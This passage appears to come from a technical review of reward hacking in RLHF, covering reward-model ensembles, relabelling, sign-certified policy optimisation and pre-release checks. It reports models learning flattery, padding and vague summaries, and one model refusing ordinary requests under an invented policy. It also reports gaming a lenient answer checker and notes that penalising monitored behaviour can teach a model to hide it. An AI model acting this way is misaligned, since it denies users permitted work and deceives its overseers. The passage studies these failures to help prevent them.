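Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models' mistakes differ. They pretrained five small language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

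In best-of-n sampling on summaries, a single reward model of the largest size gave a win rate of 85.3% over the starting model, as judged by a bigger reward model. An ensemble of reward models that shared the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of separately pretrained ones reached 90%. But separate pretraining is expensive, and most developers start from an existing model.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some biases. When Eisenstein and colleagues used these ensembles in reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. The researchers suggest that training pushes the policy towards text unlike the reward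 models' training data, where the models can all make the same errors.

Other attempts to combine several evaluators have worked no better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy on school mathematics still collapsed late in training while the reward rose. When Ono and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models on the Reddit task, Pythia's win rate fell from 15.7% to 6.1%. Using larger reward models did not help.

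### Fresh labels for the current policy

Reward models usually learn from responses the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, those responses become less representative of what it writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that even unlimited labels on the old responses may not lead to the best policy, because a reward model that fits those labels as well as possible can still score the new responses incorrectly.

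The direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue. The over-optimisation formula from earlier, d(a − b log d), suggests how much this could help. Suppose a run goes so far that its quality returns to the starting level. If relabelling halfway restarts the curve, each half covers a distance of d/2, and the total gain becomes

2 × (d/2) × (a − b log(d/2)) = d(a − b log d) + b × d × log 2

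The first term is zero at this distance. The second is about 1.9 times the highest gain the single reward model could have produced. This assumes that a and b stay the same in both halves and that the distances add up, which is probably too optimistic.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback on instruction following. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, but performance gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could develop. Other ways of starting a round often failed to undo earlier over-optimisation, so new labels are more useful before over-optimisation occurs than afterwards.

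Developers can also retrain the reward model with importance weighting, which gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to write. In a single run by Ono and colleagues, retraining this way every 100,000 samples raised Pythia's final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%.

Collecting new labels during training helps only if they favor the intended behavior. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training and still rewarded copying, and more thumbs-up ratings would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people.

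### Sign-certified policy optimisation

Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often comes from wrong advantage signs, which make bad responses more likely. Their method, sign-certified policy optimisation, estimates how easily each sign could flip and reduces the influence of those that could flip easily.

A typical reward model takes the dot product of a response's features (its final hidden vector, h) and a list of weights, w, then adds a constant. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant cancels:

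advantage = w · (h − average h of the group)

If the weights in w were slightly different, the advantage would be different too. A change of length ε can shift it by at most ε times the distance between the response's features and the group average. The smallest change that would flip the sign is therefore

Δ = |advantage| / distance from the group's average features

A response has a small Δ if its score is close to the average or its features are unusual. Sign-certified optimisation multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Here is an invented group of four responses with ε = 0.2:

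| Response | Advantage | Distance | Δ | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| B | +0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| C | −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Ono and colleagues call this down-weighting, but for B it reverses the update. They set ε so that a chosen share of each batch, between 10% and 50%, falls below it. All of those responses get negative multipliers, including some that must have had the right sign to begin with.

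The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm. These are win rates against reference answers, as judged by a stronger model:

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble of three | Sign-certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
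| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, Dr. GRPO reversed the intended result, leaving both models worse than before reinforcement learning. Sign-certified training improved both, although the larger model's gain of 2.9 points is within the variation between runs. It did not help Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, where a competing method that keeps the policy close to familiar responses reached 78.3%.

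The 39-point improvement for Pythia 1B comes mostly from avoiding the late collapse. Stopping Dr. GRPO at its best point would have given about 56%, 4 points less than the sign-certified result. The gap also narrowed with about five times as many preference pairs, with Dr. GRPO reaching 63.3% and the best sign-certified run 68.0%.

The reward model did stay more accurate with sign-certified training. On pairs of responses from the current Pythia policy, it agreed with the gold model 62.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% with Dr. GRPO and 50% by chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from treating small advantages as unreliable. A simpler version that ignored the distance between features reached 54.3%.

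The method adds almost no computing time and needs neither extra reward models nor the original preference data. It still needs a KL penalty, since at β = 0.001 the gold score collapsed with or without the method. It also needs a good choice of ε. For Pythia 1B, setting ε so that 10% of responses fell below it gave a win rate of 20.3%, while 40% gave 60.0%. The researchers chose the best setting using the gold model, which a developer of a real product doesn't have.

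Some errors are also stable. If a reward model strongly and consistently prefers flattery, the sign for a flattering response is hard to flip, so the method treats it as reliable. One of the paper's sample summaries is of a post by a teenager who doesn't know how to let a girl down. It is much more coherent than the Dr. GRPO version but still ends with "Help!", much like the over-optimised summaries of 2020.

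### Checks before and during release

Each of these methods has settings to choose, so developers need a measure of the intended behaviour that was not used in training. One example is the comparison with the previous model in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

A separate judge isn't always independent of the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models missed some of the decline that another judge detected. Liu and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained Llama-3.1-8B using a judge that reasoned before scoring. The model learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it replied that it could not write any text. The gold judge gave this reply a 9, the highest score. On a public creative-writing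 benchmark with a different judge, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

Anyone who read a few of those replies would have seen the problem, so developers need to check automatic scores against samples that people read. They should also be wary of adding such checks to the reward, because penalising a model for what a monitor detects can teach it to hide bad behaviour rather than behave better.

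Small trial runs can expose a bad reward using little compute, but they don't always predict the result of the full run. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5%, because the checker rejected each of those answers on other problems, which made the model less likely to give it on any problem through the shared weights. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with individual runs between 2% and 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points, although the checker's scores were about equally high.

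Developers should run trials with the same settings as the full run wherever possible, and repeat them with several random seeds. Trials can also help developers decide which faults to repair. Li and colleagues compared pairs of repairs that removed the same number of the checker's errors, and found that true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. They recommend first fixing the wrong answers that the model gives to many different problems.

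Whoever notices a problem also needs the authority to act. The labelers who read GPT-2's explicit text could not stop the run, and OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Developers can decide before training which results will stop a run or a launch, and who can stop it without waiting for approval. They also need to keep earlier checkpoints so that they can return to a better version. In Ono and colleagues' Dr. GRPO run, Pythia's win rate was 56% at an earlier checkpoint but 21% at the last one.
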